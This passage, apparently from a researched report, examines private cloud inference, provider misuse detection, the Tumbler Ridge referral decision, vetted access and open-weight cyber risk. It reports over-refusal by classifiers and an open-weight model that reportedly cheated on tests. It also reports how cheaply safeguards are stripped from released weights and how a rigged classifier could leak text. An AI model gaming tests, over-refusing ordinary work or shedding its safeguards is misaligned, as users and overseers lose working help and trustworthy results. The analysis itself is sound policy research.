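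If a server costs the same to run but produces 3% fewer tokens, each token costs about 3% more. If it produces 40% fewer, each token costs 67% more. At the median price of 53 cents per million tokens for hosted open-weight models, the price would rise to about 55 cents with the 3% loss and 88 cents with the 40% loss. These figures leave out the cost of inspecting hardware, publishing software and paying auditors, which a large provider can spread over more users than a small one. Asad and Grunseid also didn't measure how long attestation and starting a protected machine take.

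Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware with the text, because the server calculates on encrypted numbers and only the user can decrypt the result. It is still far too slow for large models. Encrypted values take up much more space than the originals, and they allow only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server must run a slow refresh. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, explain that the server must also replace steps such as exponentials and division with long chains of additions and multiplications. Their system took 366 seconds to process a 128-token input on one H100, a data-centre chip. In November 2026, You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, cut this to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 on eight. Writing the answer takes much longer. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*,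 needed just under 100 seconds per token, and *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 1.3 to 6.8 minutes, depending on the model and the length of the text. At 100 seconds per token, a model with one 350th as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about 14 hours to write a 500-token answer.

### Catching misuse without reading prompts

Apple currently defends the service mostly by limiting how much anyone can use it. Dittmar and colleagues could make roughly 1,000 requests a day with one long-lived token, and heavy use could get a token blocked for one to two months. But they could obtain six tokens from a single device before Apple stopped issuing more. During their tests, the servers also did not check the long-lived token's signature, although Apple had included that token partly so that it could later act against abuse.

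Anonymous tokens can also cause the wrong person to be penalized. *Too Private to Tell* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed that tokens stolen from one Mac worked on another. The thief's use counted against the victim's allowance, and the victim could not cancel the tokens. Apple has since released a fix. If Apple had blocked tokens for misuse before then, it could have punished a victim it had deliberately made itself unable to identify.

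These gaps do limited harm while Apple's system mainly summarises emails and rewrites notes. A provider that offered a powerful general chatbot on the same terms would need to know more about what people asked. It could run a classifier, a program that sorts text by type, inside the protected area next to the model. The classifier would check each prompt and answer, and could block a dangerous reply without reporting it. In serious cases it could send the provider a short report giving, for example, one of eight types of misuse and one of four levels of severity. Attestation would let the user's device check that the software could send nothing else. OpenAI's August 2026 system for business customers reports similarly little, but relies on storage that the customer controls rather than on protected hardware.

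Eight types and four levels make 32 possible reports, so each carries at most five bits. That is too little to reproduce the text of a letter, but a report marked "self-harm, severe" still reveals the most sensitive fact about a conversation. A classifier rigged to leak text could also encode it across many reports, since 1,000 linked reports would carry 5,000 bits, enough for about 600 characters. The provider would therefore have to cap the number of reports as well as their size.

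Users need to know what the classifier looks for, but if the provider publishes it, anyone can test harmful requests at home until one gets through. The provider could keep the classifier's weights secret and publish only the code that limits its reports. Users could then verify how much information leaves the server, but not what triggers a report. A government could secretly order the provider to make the classifier report political speech, and the public log would show only that something had changed.

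Mistakes would also be hard to correct. If a classifier flagged a nurse's question about overdoses, nobody at the provider could read the conversation and see that it was harmless. The nurse could appeal to get the account back by handing over the text, but would give up privacy in doing so. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, the provider might learn that an account had triggered several severe warnings about violence, but staff would have no text to assess or give to the police. If the software released the full text after a severe warning, staff could assess it, but a false alarm would expose a harmless user's private conversation.

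Some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests, which was Anthropic's reason for keeping prompts for 30 days. A server that deletes everything after each reply can't detect them. The server could keep a short history in protected memory, and Apple already does something similar for conversations. The contents list of Apple's security guide, as ConductAtlas recorded it, describes an agent with "bounded cross-request state" over a lasting connection. But someone who spreads an attack over several days and anonymous tokens would look like several people. To connect the requests, the provider would need a lasting identifier for each user, which would weaken the anonymity that Apple built its token system to protect.

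Fully encrypted computing sharpens the conflict. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) proposes a check that works on encrypted text to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In principle, a server could use the encrypted result to blank out a harmful answer, but only the user could decrypt that result, so the provider would not learn that anyone had attempted a jailbreak.

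### Private, but still rented

Private cloud inference gives individuals most of the privacy of a local model without requiring a $6,000 graphics card. If a patient sends a letter to Apple's server, the server deletes it after replying, so a court can't obtain it from Apple later. Copies on the patient's own computer remain, as they would with a local model.

The owner of the service still decides what runs and for how long. Dittmar and colleagues found no setting that kept Apple's AI features on the device, and the Mac didn't notify users when it sent a request to the cloud. In their tests from December 2025 to March 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview outscored Apple's cloud model by 17 to 23% on a standard knowledge test. Apple has since introduced new models built with Gemini technology. The new models may well give users better answers, but users couldn't choose another model before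 the change or keep the old one after it.

A technically skilled user can regain some of that control by installing an open-weight model on a rented server, and protected hardware would also keep the host from reading the prompts. But the host can still shut down a protected machine at any time, as *AMD SEV-SNP* makes clear, so the hardware would not guarantee continued access.

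## How cloud providers detect misuse and close accounts

Unlike Apple, most cloud providers can read what customers send, and they use that access to look for misuse. But their software flags so many harmless users that staff have to check before the company closes an account or calls the police.

### Checks on who is signing up

Before a user types a prompt, the provider usually has their email address, payment method and IP address. Checks at this stage mainly catch people in countries the provider doesn't serve and people it has already banned. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to users it estimates are under 18.

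These checks reveal little about what a new customer intends to do, and the account holder may not be the person typing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an account that belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, criminals used an access key stolen from a company for about three weeks, so the provider's records would have linked their activity to the victim.

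### What the model refuses by itself

Providers train models to refuse plainly harmful requests and, increasingly, to notice harm that becomes clear only over a whole conversation. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives refusal results with the other safeguards switched off. OpenAI built many of the tests from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, so the scores don't measure how often Astra fails in everyday use.

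The clearest figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker puts hostile text on a web page or in a file to take control of a model that is working for someone else. Astra resisted 99.79% of automated attacks of this kind, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. Most refusals protect other people from misuse by the user, but this resistance protects the user.

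OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more kinds of requests from users it has flagged as high-risk, so two people can ask the same question and get different answers.

### Classifiers and what they cost

The classifiers that check prompts and answers are usually small models, which the provider can retrain without changing the main one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of Anthropic's classifiers, tested on 5,000 conversations, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7% compared with the model alone.

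*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, which uses less computation and checks each answer together with its question while the model is still writing. A probe first applies a simple formula to the main model's intermediate results. This adds almost no computation because the model has to calculate those results anyway. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the scores from both.

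Anthropic compared versions by having outsiders try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It counted a serious weakness whenever a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
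|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks on prompts and answers | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost saving is impressive. If the older system still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the new one would add less than 1%. The security gain over the two middle rows is much less certain, because the last row is based on a single weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. The paper also compares the new refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but its table lists 0.073% for the older system, which makes the improvement much smaller. All these tests concern weapons of mass destruction, so they don't measure how well classifiers catch scams or threats.

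Wrongful refusals can be far more common when a provider is cautious. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. In a small test on seconds0.pages.dev, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions. It blocked every high-school biology question and 73% of the virology questions, but none in mathematics or philosophy.

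On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut these biology diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic expected the change to help people who wanted to understand laboratory results, among others. Before then, the patient with the hospital letter might well have got her explanation of her kidney function from the weaker model.

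*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, defends the trade-off by arguing that without the classifiers, the public would have had the weaker model for every question. That is a good answer for most users, but less so for professional biologists, who in August still couldn't use Fable 5 for drug development.

### Why most flags are false alarms

As an invented example, suppose one chat in a million is malicious, and a classifier detects 99% of malicious chats but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A good classifier can come close to those detection and false-positive rates. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' tests, a probe calibrated to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats let about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attacks succeed.

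| In a billion chats | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 990 |
| Harmless | 999,999,000 | 999,999 |

Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. That may be acceptable if a flag just blocks an answer, since each of the million harmless chats flagged loses one reply. But if each flag closed an account, the provider would ban roughly a thousand harmless people for every malicious one. Reading all the flagged chats at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for 46 people.

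Considering all of an account's chats together helps much more than slightly improving the classifier. Suppose the billion chats come from ten million accounts with 100 chats each, and false alarms occur at random. About 1,500 harmless accounts would then get three or more flags, few enough for staff to read. An account with ten malicious chats would almost certainly get that many flags too, so staff would read it as well.

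False alarms tend to recur for the same users. A toxicologist or a crime novelist may set off the same classifier every week, and a count of flags can't distinguish them from a poisoner, so someone has to read what they wrote. Counting flags also misses a person who sends one dangerous request and never returns.

### From a pattern to a closed account

Reviewing a whole account can expose a project whose separate parts look innocent. Anthropic describes a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude for price quotes, tender documents and supplier lists. Each request could have come from an ordinary office. They showed an attempt to buy goods for Russian defence customers when read alongside briefings in which the manager explained how to get round European export controls. OpenAI also combines warning signs from separate conversations, and has tested this on difficult conversations about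 self-harm and violence.

Investigators use outside leads as well as the provider's own software. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and public sources among the places its leads come from. Staff then work out what the person was doing and, where they can, who it is. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI investigated after a tip from WhatsApp and later shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

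Such tips matter because one provider rarely sees a whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that these groups combine AI with websites and social media accounts and sometimes use different models for different steps. For example, WhatsApp may see the messages victims receive, while OpenAI sees someone drafting them.

When OpenAI closes an account, it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones, according to a summary of its *Our commitment to community safety*. Banned users sometimes return quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that let virologists use Claude from countries where the company offers no service, and the operator was back within days.

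### What the threat reports found

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and attempts to copy its models. In the most extensive espionage case, a group that Anthropic links to the Russian state used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. People chose the targets, and software agents did much of the routine work.

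Of the six cases that involved weapons, three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests.

The biology cases were harder to judge. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The classifier did little to stop two researchers whose toxin work could have led to either medicines or poisons. Anthropic had designed it to prevent novices from acquiring known weapons of mass destruction, but these researchers were experts working on new substances.

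OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that used fake personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators also asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which revealed some of their security precautions to OpenAI.

Figures for closed accounts are incomplete. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but these were only the cases with enough detail to study. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks since February 2024, and one network can have many accounts. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because malicious groups can also use accounts for ordinary work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was developing a drone swarm, and the group had used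 eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

We can't calculate a detection rate from these numbers, because nobody knows how many people misused the models unnoticed. The 832 bans would cover about 83% of misusing accounts if there were 1,000, but less than 2% if there were 50,000. An increase from one report to the next could mean more misuse or better detection. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and new, and says they aren't typical. The cases do show that serious misuse can continue for some time before anyone stops it. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals, though only with Anthropic's weaker models.

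In two of the weapons cases, the users had tools besides Claude. A Chinese researcher who built software for attacking air defences also ran a self-hosted model on an internal network. The Yemeni group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline and without Claude. Anthropic could close these users' accounts, but it couldn't see or stop what they did on their own machines.

### The decision not to call the police about Tumbler Ridge

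An automated system at OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described these events in a letter to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February, 16 days after the shooting.

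About a dozen employees had debated the question, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026). OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. The company has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered the shooter's second account only after her name became public.

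OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. Staff can now refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a method and a time, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds in its software. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules. She also wrote that OpenAI had made some of the changes several months before her letter, so it may have had broader criteria before the shooting without applying them to accounts it had already closed.

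Public authorities have had trouble examining the decision. According to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026), British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked in February for the company's policies and details of the shooter's interactions, but OpenAI did not comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the material. OpenAI then asked a court to review the order. *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the province's attorney general has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code.

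The failure may also have begun before the debate about calling the police. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers a media report that ChatGPT advised the shooter on weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies. If the allegation is true, the model failed to refuse, and a better rule for calling the police would not have fixed that.

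### Should providers report more people?

People who want more reporting can point out that OpenAI understood the warning well enough to ban the user but did not report it. The police might have been able to connect it with other things they knew about her, which a company that sees only text can't do.

The objection to police referrals is that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. If sharing a dark thought can lead to a police visit, a private tool becomes a form of surveillance, and people in distress may stop looking for help there. A referral can also give the police conversations for which they would otherwise need a warrant. O'Leary defends OpenAI's caution partly by citing the privacy of the vast majority who use ChatGPT responsibly. OpenAI has an interest in that argument, since it also excuses the company's silence, but the argument has support because far more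 people write about killing than ever attempt it. A looser rule will therefore mostly add harmless people to those referred.

How much this matters depends on where in the process the rule applies. Sending every automatic flag to the police would overwhelm them with false alarms and expose a huge number of innocent users. The Tumbler Ridge case doesn't support doing that, because people had read the conversations, closed the account over violent content and disagreed about what to do next. Very few accounts get that far, so a lower threshold for referring them would reduce privacy much less. Outsiders could judge the new threshold better if OpenAI published how many people it refers and how often the police find a real danger. O'Leary's letter commits the company to working with Canada on transparency about referrals but does not promise these figures.

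### Appeals by wrongly banned users

A user whose harmless question is refused can try again or ask elsewhere, but a user who is banned by mistake has to persuade the company that made the mistake to restore the account. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for cyber misuse.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons when they suspend an account and to handle complaints. Anthropic's *System trust reporting* includes reports on enforcement and complaints under that law, but only for certain features of Claude.ai. Elsewhere, users depend largely on the company's own procedure.

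A toxicologist appealing a ban can't explain the conversation that caused it without knowing which one it was, but a provider that gives detailed reasons also teaches real offenders what to avoid. A human reviewer can often settle an appeal by rereading the conversation, without revealing how the detection software works, which is another reason to keep people involved. The share of bans that a provider reverses on appeal would give a minimum for its error rate. The true rate would be higher because some wrongly banned users open an account with a competitor instead of appealing.

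### Vetted access and Project Glasswing

Providers increasingly restrict the use of their strongest models according to who is asking as well as what they ask. Anthropic built two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on the same underlying model. Anyone can pay for Fable 5, which has classifiers that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other subjects. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic first offered it only to selected partners through Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that find and fix flaws in important software.

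OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what it calls a critical level of hacking ability. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reserves the most advanced security work for a group of testers and plans to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Anthropic has a separate scheme for life scientists.

Providers vet users because some tasks are identical for attackers and defenders. A request to search a hospital's software for unknown flaws can be worded the same way whether the user wants to repair them or break in. Anthropic concluded from its toxin cases that classifiers can't reliably detect an expert's intent, so it now considers trusted-user programmes the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities.

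Credentials don't prove good intentions either. The researcher who worked on bird flu had a credible institutional background, and some of the virologists on the banned platform worked at recognised civilian institutes. A vetting programme that checks only whether applicants have a real employer would have approved some of them. Vetting also has to cover what the employer does with the results, and monitoring has to continue after approval.

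Vetting also gives a few gatekeepers a lot of influence over who can defend themselves. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, complains that the US government is now picking winners, since it was among Astra's first testers and helped write the access programme for the biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1. Large companies have the staff to apply and the contacts to get noticed, but a volunteer who maintains software that thousands of hospitals use may have neither. Without a place in such a programme, she has to use the public model, and Anthropic acknowledged in September that the classifiers on Fable 5.1 would still block some harmless security work.

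## Safeguards and misuse after a model has been downloaded

A volunteer who can't get into a vetting programme can download an open-weight model and check her software for flaws without a classifier interrupting her, but an attacker can use the same model to look for those flaws too. The model's developer can't stop the attack and probably won't know about it.

### Which protections come with the weights

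A developer can limit misuse during training by teaching the model to refuse harmful requests and by leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Both protections come with the download, but the classifiers, account reviews and bans that a provider applies on its own servers do not.

| Protection | Does it come with the weights? | Can the person running the model avoid it? |
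|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, usually at low cost |
| Gaps in the training data | Yes | Partly, by supplying the missing material |
| Classifiers that check prompts and answers | No | Yes, by not installing any |
| Account reviews and bans | No | There is no account to review |
| Corrected versions | No | Yes, by keeping the old version |
| Recall of the model | No | Nobody can recall a copy |

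Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost, because it only has to suppress an existing behaviour, not teach a new skill. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But it added that people who run such a model themselves can bypass its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks.

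A developer can delete a released model's files from its own page, but not from other people's computers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. Excessive caution is much easier to correct. Anthropic loosened the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5 within months, and a developer that has kept its weights private can still publish them later.

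### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Filtering the training data gives longer-lasting protection than trained refusals, at least for factual knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. When they then tried to teach the models the missing material, the filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier protections, which developers had added to finished models, mostly failed within a few dozen steps. Filtering did not measurably reduce unrelated abilities.

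However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter had removed. The researchers also measured knowledge with test questions, which are only a rough guide to whether someone could carry out an attack. Training on 300 million tokens also takes little compute. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, it needs about 12 billion billion operations, or roughly nine hours on one data-centre chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. The experiment is good evidence that filtering would hinder a casual attacker, but much weaker evidence that it would hinder a state laboratory with its own data.

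Filters also make mistakes when they sort billions of documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to confine everything a model learned about one subject to a separate group of weights, which the developer could delete before release. When some documents were mislabeled, this worked better than filtering. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with an earlier method of making models forget. But they tested it on small models, for instance by removing biology from one trained on Wikipedia, so it is unclear how well it would work on a leading model.

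Knowledge of hacking is harder to filter out of a model than knowledge of biology, because repairing a program and attacking one both require understanding how programs fail. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

### The release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent that time testing the model with vetted security partners, then published all 320 billion parameters under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute the model with almost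 no restrictions.

Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are in the weights. Z.ai defended the release by arguing that advanced defensive tools should reach small security teams and open-source developers, not just the partners of a few closed-model companies.

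*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) states that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. That is true of the full-size files, but at 4 bits per parameter the weights take up 160 GB and would fit in an Apple computer with 512 GB of memory. Attackers can also rent a server by the hour, so the price of hardware keeps out fewer attackers than ordinary users.

### How well GLM-5.3 can attack

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3. The tests compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. In one test, each model had to turn a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a complete exploit (a working attack). Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos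 Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance.

In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but put it about four months behind the best American models. The security company Irregular then tested the published weights on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for any open-weight model.

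| Tester and task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: complete exploits on ExploitBench | 12% of attempts | Mythos Preview: 14% |
| Anthropic: full control of open-source programs | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2: 0% |
| CAISI: ExploitBench | 61.1% | Best American score: 100% |
| CAISI: ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best American score: 44.4% |
| Irregular: simulated attacks | 3 of 13 | No earlier open-weight model did better |

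Anthropic and CAISI both used ExploitBench but scored it differently. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits in single attempts. If each attempt had a 12% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 32% of the time, even without partial credit. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American models of September, while Anthropic compared it with one from April. The two findings are consistent because a model can match the best of April and still be well behind the best of September.

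Irregular found a reason to be careful with some of these scores in a separate test, in which it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, sometimes by giving it an early clue. The model might therefore do worse on a company's private software, but a great deal of private software contains open-source parts that the model may know just as well.

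### How easily its safeguards failed

GLM-5.3 refuses more than 90% of clearly harmful requests when asked directly, but it refused none of Irregular's tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Open release explains part of this difference, because some of the techniques require access that a closed provider doesn't give.

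Anthropic also removed the refusals from a copy of the weights. Vonk reports that this cost about $4,400 and that Anthropic thought an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused only 2 to 12% of clearly harmful requests and did no worse on science questions. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the release.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Vonk points out that its report may be sincere but is also commercially convenient. CAISI and Irregular also found that the model has strong hacking ability, so that finding doesn't depend on Anthropic. Anthropic's claim that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" is more debatable. Z.ai added safeguards and delayed releasing the weights, but once the weights were out, neither measure could stop anyone willing to spend $1,200.

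### Has anyone traced an attack to the model?

On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. Earlier, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had quoted a security consultant who had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. But those hackers may never have used the model successfully.

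Later in October, so many critical software flaws became public that people began to call the month "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described the month as the moment when cyber risks from AI started to materialise. Even so, Lambert saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to repair software. The disclosures are evidence that people found many flaws, but they don't show that attackers used a downloaded model to exploit them.

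A month later, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, listed recent failures that included a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at several software companies. They name no AI model as the tool used in these attacks, and some of the failures had other causes, such as a faulty router upgrade that grounded flights. The list supports the view that security got worse in the autumn, but not that GLM-5.3 was responsible.

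Lambert's point about the lack of traced attacks is good evidence against a large wave of attacks, but not against a dozen. When someone misuses a cloud model, the provider has a record and may publish it, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their threat reports. A downloaded model leaves no record with a provider, and a victim usually sees only the finished attack. If investigators could publicly trace 5% of serious attacks to the model used, the chance that they had traced none would be about 51% after 13 attacks and less than 1% after 100.

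### What a delay of several months gives defenders

AISI measured how far open-weight models were behind closed ones in hacking by finding earlier closed models with similar scores. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. One of these attacks was a 32-step break-in to a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind.

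AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. But its simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, so a model that succeeded there might not succeed against a well-defended company. The open-weight models were also cheap to run. A long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at list prices and $85 with either of the Claude models.

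In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed models. CAISI estimated about four months for the same model, so the choice of tests changes the estimate by two or three months. These figures aren't enough to tell whether the gap grew or shrank between July and October.

During these months, defenders with access to the best closed models can repair flaws before an open-weight model makes them easier to find. Suppose they need f months to find a flaw, r months to write a fix and d months to install it everywhere. An open-weight model that arrives L months after the closed one finds the flaw already gone if

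f + r + d < L.

If L is four months and each stage takes one month, they finish a month early. A hospital that updates its scanners only once a year could remain exposed for another ten months.

Firefox is the best example of defenders using their time well. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. The weights of GLM-5.3 came out at the end of August, so Mozilla had more than three months to get those fixes to users.

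But attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Anthropic got similar results with Mythos Preview, which built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help. Once a fix is public, only the time until users install it matters, so a longer wait for the next open-weight model doesn't help them. Software companies can protect users better by delivering updates faster.

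### Sexual abuse imagery

The strongest evidence that local models matter for misuse concerns child sexual abuse imagery. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The charity reported that offenders could download everything they needed and produce images offline, where nobody could detect it. It found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, but did not distinguish between local and cloud models.

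In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with using Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image model, to make thousands of sexual images of children. Investigators learned of him because Instagram reported his account for distributing such images. If he had kept them to himself, no company could have noticed.

Cloud models can cause this harm too. In January 2026 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X after reports that people were using its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs and make sexualised images of children. X could restrict Grok for all users, but nobody can restrict every copy of Stable Diffusion already on people's computers.

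### Fraud

Publicly documented cases of AI-assisted fraud mainly involve cloud services. The scam group in Cambodia that OpenAI investigated used ChatGPT. Criminals have also sold their own chatbots by subscription. In 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a service for writing fraudulent business emails whose seller said it ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. Two years later Cato Networks found two newer services under the same name, one using Grok and the other Mixtral, an open-weight model.

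Open weights helped some of these sellers because no developer could cut them off, but their customers still rented access. Nobody has shown how much fraud comes from models that criminals run on their own machines. Scammers don't need a leading model to write a convincing email, so stopping the next open-weight release would do little to hinder those who already have an older one.

### Malware

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that used an AI model to write its commands during an attack. The team linked the malware to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, is open-weight, but the malware used it through Hugging Face's online service instead of running it locally, so the host could in principle have recorded and blocked the requests.

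A month later the security company ESET found PromptLock, ransomware designed to use OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b without OpenAI's servers. It turned out to be an experiment by researchers at New York University, so it is good evidence that malware can use a self-hosted model, but not that criminals were doing so.

Many of the best-documented attacks used cloud models. In 2025, Anthropic found a group it linked to the Chinese state using Claude for espionage, and later one it linked to the Russian state. Such cases are well documented partly because cloud providers investigate their own users and publish what they find. Nobody has comparable information about people who run models privately, so we can't tell from these cases whether attackers use cloud or local models more.

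### Would attackers manage without the new model?

Supporters of open release argue for judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds. Their case depends on whether attackers have good alternatives, whether lack of AI is what holds them back, whether defenders gain as much as attackers, and whether anyone can fix a mistake.

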